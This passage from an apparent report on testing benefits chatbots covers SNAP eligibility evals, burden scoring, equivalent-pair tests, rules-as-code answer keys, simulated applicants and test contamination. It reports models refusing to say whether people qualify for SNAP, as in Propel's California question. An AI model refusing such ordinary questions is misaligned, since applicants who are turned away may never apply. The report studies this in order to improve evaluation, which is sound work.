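where F is the accuracy score on a scale from 0 to 1 and T is the number of turns in the conversation. With perfect accuracy, 12 turns would score 89 and 31 turns would score 76, so the formula does register the care worker's extra effort. But random guessing, which takes no turns at all, scored 36.3. That was better than every method in the study except ProADA, the system that asked for missing facts. The formula also gives a yes-or-no question the same weight as one that sends someone looking for a year of payslips. Reporting accuracy and burden separately avoids rewarding a system for not asking.

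### Counting everyone who started

A fair test counts what happens to every applicant, including those who never get a decision. Suppose 100 entitled people use each of two systems. The first approves 88, wrongly denies eight, wrongly discourages one and passes three to staff, who approve them. The second also approves 88 and passes three to staff, who approve them, but it wrongly denies one and wrongly discourages eight. Each system wrongly turns away nine people. But if the tester counts only the systems' own decisions, the first is right in 88 of 96 cases (92%) and the second in 88 of 89 (99%). The second scores higher because most of the people it failed left without a decision, so the tester didn't count them.

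The tester should therefore count wrongful denials, wrongful discouragement and correct escalations separately. An escalation is correct if the case needed a person's judgement and reached someone with the authority to resolve it. The tester should also count needless escalations and record what staff finally decided. Otherwise, a system that passed everything to staff would never appear to make a mistake. Some test applicants should be ineligible, because a system that approved everyone would never wrongly deny anybody.

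Giving up is the hardest outcome to simulate. If a tester tells a simulated applicant to leave after the third repeated question, the dropout rate reflects the tester's assumption about patience. Testers can still use such a rule to compare two versions of a chatbot, but not to forecast how many real people will leave. However, comparing burden only among people who finish leaves out those who found the process hardest.

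### Propel's case for scoring usefulness

An answer can contain no factual errors and still be unhelpful. Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM eval* argues that a focus on literal accuracy alone might lead a model to refuse to say whether anyone qualifies for SNAP, because eligibility depends on facts the person hasn't given. The model might even refuse because only state staff can decide eligibility. Someone who gets such a refusal may well not apply.

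Propel tests four capabilities: factual knowledge, such as income limits; awareness of context, especially which state the person lives in; practical help with problems such as denials; and communication that suits SNAP users. To test communication, Propel asked models what someone should do about a letter demanding repayment of $3,000 in overpaid benefits. A second model then judged whether the answer suited a sixth-grade reader (about 11 or 12 years old).

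In one pair of questions, a person with no income and $10,000 in the bank asks whether they qualify for SNAP. The model must answer yes, no or "refuse". The right answer is no in Texas, which limits the savings of all SNAP applicants, and yes in California, where most people face no such limit. OpenAI's models all got the California question wrong or refused to answer it.

Another question is when someone on SNAP must report a new job, and the best answer is "it depends". In a more specific version, the person lives in California and has no income reporting threshold, so the right answer is that they can wait until their next report or renewal. Only one of the seven models, OpenAI's o1, got this version right.

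Propel's examples cover 25 questions, on which models from early 2025 scored between 48% and 80%. The questions are too few and the models too old for these scores to be a good guide to current systems. The method remains more useful than the scores. Willison (2025) notes in *Building a SNAP LLM eval* that Propel's first step involved no code. An expert used many models and noted which answers were good, mediocre or bad. Propel still has a person read the longer answers behind failures, which often suggests a new test question.

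The argument for usefulness is persuasive, but rewarding direct answers puts people with unusual circumstances at risk. A plain "yes" is right for most Californians with $10,000 but wrong for the few who face a limit. A better scoring rule would give points for telling people they probably qualify, naming the fact that could change this, and explaining how to apply. A refusal would get no points, and a plain "yes" would get only the first.

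### Equivalent pairs, step by step

An equivalent pair shows whether a system treats someone worse because of a feature that is irrelevant under the rules. The tester starts with an ordinary case for which an expert has given the right answer and the reason for it. They then change one surface feature, check that nothing else has changed, and run both cases the same number of times. The table gives three examples, all involving a woman and her young son.

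| Pair | Ordinary case | Unusual case | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Her name is Sari Wijaya | Her only name is Sari | Approval, with no demand to explain a missing surname |
| Document | She has a lease in her own name | She has a signed letter from her aunt, and the state accepts either | Approval, with no further proof of address |
| Family | She shares a flat with a friend but buys and cooks food separately | She shares a flat with her aunt but buys and cooks food separately | A household of two, without the other adult's wages |

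Suppose a tester runs 100 such pairs. The system gets both cases right in 82 pairs and both wrong in six. In ten pairs it gets only the ordinary case right, and in two it gets only the unusual one right. Its accuracy is 92% on ordinary cases and 84% on unusual ones. If the feature made no difference, a split at least as uneven as ten to two would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The six pairs with two wrong answers also matter, because a system can treat both cases the same way and still be wrong.

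The tester should then compare the burden within each pair. If Sari, who has only one name, needs nine more exchanges than Sari Wijaya, the system has added those nine, because the rules require nothing more of her. Testers can already build pairs for testing accuracy from the SNAP questions that Gosciak and colleagues published, but using pairs to compare burden is still a proposal.

A chatbot that ignored every detail about names and families would pass all these tests, so the tester also needs pairs in which the answer should change. The correct answer changes, for example, if the woman and her aunt buy food and cook together, or if she is 21 and the other adult is her mother. Propel's Texas and California questions work the same way.

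It can be hard to tell whether two cases are equivalent. Toles and colleagues wrote a short program for each benefit so that it runs exactly the same lines of code for two households only if they qualify, or fail to qualify, for the same reasons. A tester could use these programs to reject pairs that reach the same result by different rules. This check can't settle the document example unless the program also represents which proofs the state accepts.

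### Where do the right answers come from?

Expert rubrics can cover things that are hard to put into a program, such as whether an answer explains the next step, but they depend on who writes and applies them. In Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, researchers at Georgetown scored chatbots' answers about SNAP and Medicaid separately on three criteria. Answers about household situations scored 90% for being current and specific to the state, 54% for completeness and 100% for relevance. A single average would have hidden how much these answers left out. The models date from 2024, and the two people who scored the answers were not experts in the states' policies, so the scoring method is more useful than the scores themselves.

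Programs that encode the rules, like PolicyEngine's, are another source of answers. New Zealand began a programme for such "rules as code" in 2018, and Denmark has required new laws to be "digital-ready" since the same year, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that most of this work is still at the pilot stage. In the United States, the government technology team 18F built a prototype that encodes the federal SNAP rules, and USDA and policy experts validated its core, according to Digital Government Hub's *Project Snapshot* (2022). The Georgetown researchers found in 2025 that no US government agency had made its eligibility code open source, so outsiders who want such a program have to write their own.

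In a recent example, the GitHub user jcatster7 published 199 test cases for SNAP, Medicaid and four other US programmes in *benefits-as-code*. Two computer programs written in different languages give the same results, to the cent, on all 199. This makes a coding error less likely, but both programs come from the same project, so they could contain the same misreading of the law.

Comparing programs written by separate teams is a stronger check. *Catala* (2021), which describes a programming language for law, encoded the 27 articles on French family benefits and compared the results with those of an existing program, OpenFisca. The results differed for families with one child in France's overseas territories, where the law lifts an income cap. A tester who relied on the program with the error would mark correct answers about these families as mistakes. Rare exceptions are the easiest rules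 to leave out of a program, and anyone who checks it only on ordinary families is least likely to notice their absence.

Language models could write such programs faster. *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI*, from Georgetown's Beeck Center, found that models could help turn policy into code, but that policies with complex logic still needed outside knowledge and human oversight. Newer models are much better at writing code, but the model under test still shouldn't write the answer key without an independent check, because it could make the same mistake in the key and on the test.

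Experts will also disagree, especially about unusual cases. At least two should answer each case separately, cite the rule they used, and do this before they see any model's answer, since the caseworkers in Los Angeles often followed wrong suggestions. If they disagree, the tester has to find out why:

- They may have assumed different facts, in which case the description needs more detail.
- They may be using rules from different states or dates. Experts from Missouri and West Virginia could both be right about shared custody.
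- The rule itself may be unclear. The right result is then to ask the agency or escalate the case, and a system that gives a confident answer fails.

Dropping every disputed case, though simpler, would make the test easier by removing many of the people it is meant to protect.

### Are simulated applicants too cooperative?

Zhou, Sun and colleagues also replaced their human customers with 31 language models. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The models tended to be more polite than people and to give more information at once. For example, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. If a simulated care worker mentions the kitchen in her first message, the test leaves out the main difficulty of her case.

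A simulated client can follow a script without behaving like a real person. Vals AI chose GPT-5.5 to play SNAP clients because it followed its instructions 99.89% of the time, but those instructions included points that a good answer should make. In the New York test, Toles and colleagues found that 60 of 61 simulated answers were faithful to the person's profile, although five of the 61 volunteered details that nobody had asked for.

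Simulated users can make a test harder or easier than real users would. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shoppers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated shopper, it succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. It succeeded with 39% of them on tasks where its success rate with simulated shoppers had been 60%. So subtracting a fixed amount from the simulated score wouldn't correct it. Changing only the model that played the shopper moved the agent's overall success rate by up to nine percentage points.

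The simulation was also less accurate for some groups. The average gap between simulated and real results was 11.7 points for Americans who spoke Standard American English and 20.3 points for those who spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group (39.4%, compared with 50.6% for the first). The agent in this study, GPT-4o, is old, but a benefits test could also be least reliable for the people whom the service helps least.

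Testers can make simulated users more difficult. *HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that search for social services in Indiana, using simulated users who were impatient, rambled or contradicted themselves. The agents did much worse with users who contradicted themselves. But difficult users aren't necessarily realistic. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues used what they had learned to write a more lifelike prompt for GPT-5-mini, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

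Testers can check whether their measures detect faulty simulated users by planting faults on purpose. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) altered simulated users in ten ways. Some approved broken work, some revealed all their requirements at the start, and others pursued the wrong goal. The best of four existing sets of measures caught six of the ten faults, and the set from the customer-service study caught none. The researchers' own set caught all ten, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they also chose the faults. A benefits tester could create a simulated grandmother who accepts any form the agent fills in, then check whether the test's measures detect the fault.

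The most practical answer to these problems, and the one the customer-service researchers recommend, is to use simulated people for broad comparisons and have real people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. In tests of benefits services, the real people should include some who have lived with an unusual name, family or legal status, since they will know which details they would leave out.

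### Measuring stress requires real applicants

Language models are poor substitutes for people in judging how an experience felt. GPT-5.1 rated the customer-service agent's overall performance higher than people did by 18% of the rating scale. It also gave much higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again. A model can help find accusatory sentences, but it shouldn't supply the frustration score.

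Paid volunteers who play a role are better, but their own benefits aren't at stake. Someone pretending to need SNAP can find a document request annoying without fearing that a mistake will leave her son without food. An agency needs to put the three Georgetown questions to real applicants, including those it refused and those who stopped halfway, since successful applicants tend to report less burden. The agency should also give applicants a way to reach a person throughout the test, so that nobody loses a benefit because of it.

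These measures can be used for benefits other than SNAP. Baekgaard and colleagues surveyed people in five countries about burden and time, and Georgetown's three-question and single-question scales can be adapted to any benefit. The list of needless documents has to be rewritten for each programme, because it depends on what that programme must verify.

### Keeping the test fresh

Models can learn a published test's answers in training. Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o partly because it came out before the shopping test. When a newer model produced better results, they couldn't tell whether it was more capable or had been trained on the tasks. Vals AI reduces this risk by using its 230 test questions only to produce published results.

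Outsiders can't check whether hidden answers are right. A reasonable compromise is to publish some examples and the full method, keep the current cases private, and release them once they are out of use. Changing names and amounts in public cases also helps, provided an expert checks that the answers are still right.

Changes in the law also make it possible to check whether a model has memorised the answers. When jcatster7 ran the 199 cases under the 2026 rules instead of the 2025 rules, 33 results changed. Only an amount changed in 30 of these, and the applicant's eligibility changed in the other three. A model that had memorised the 2025 answers would get those 33 wrong.
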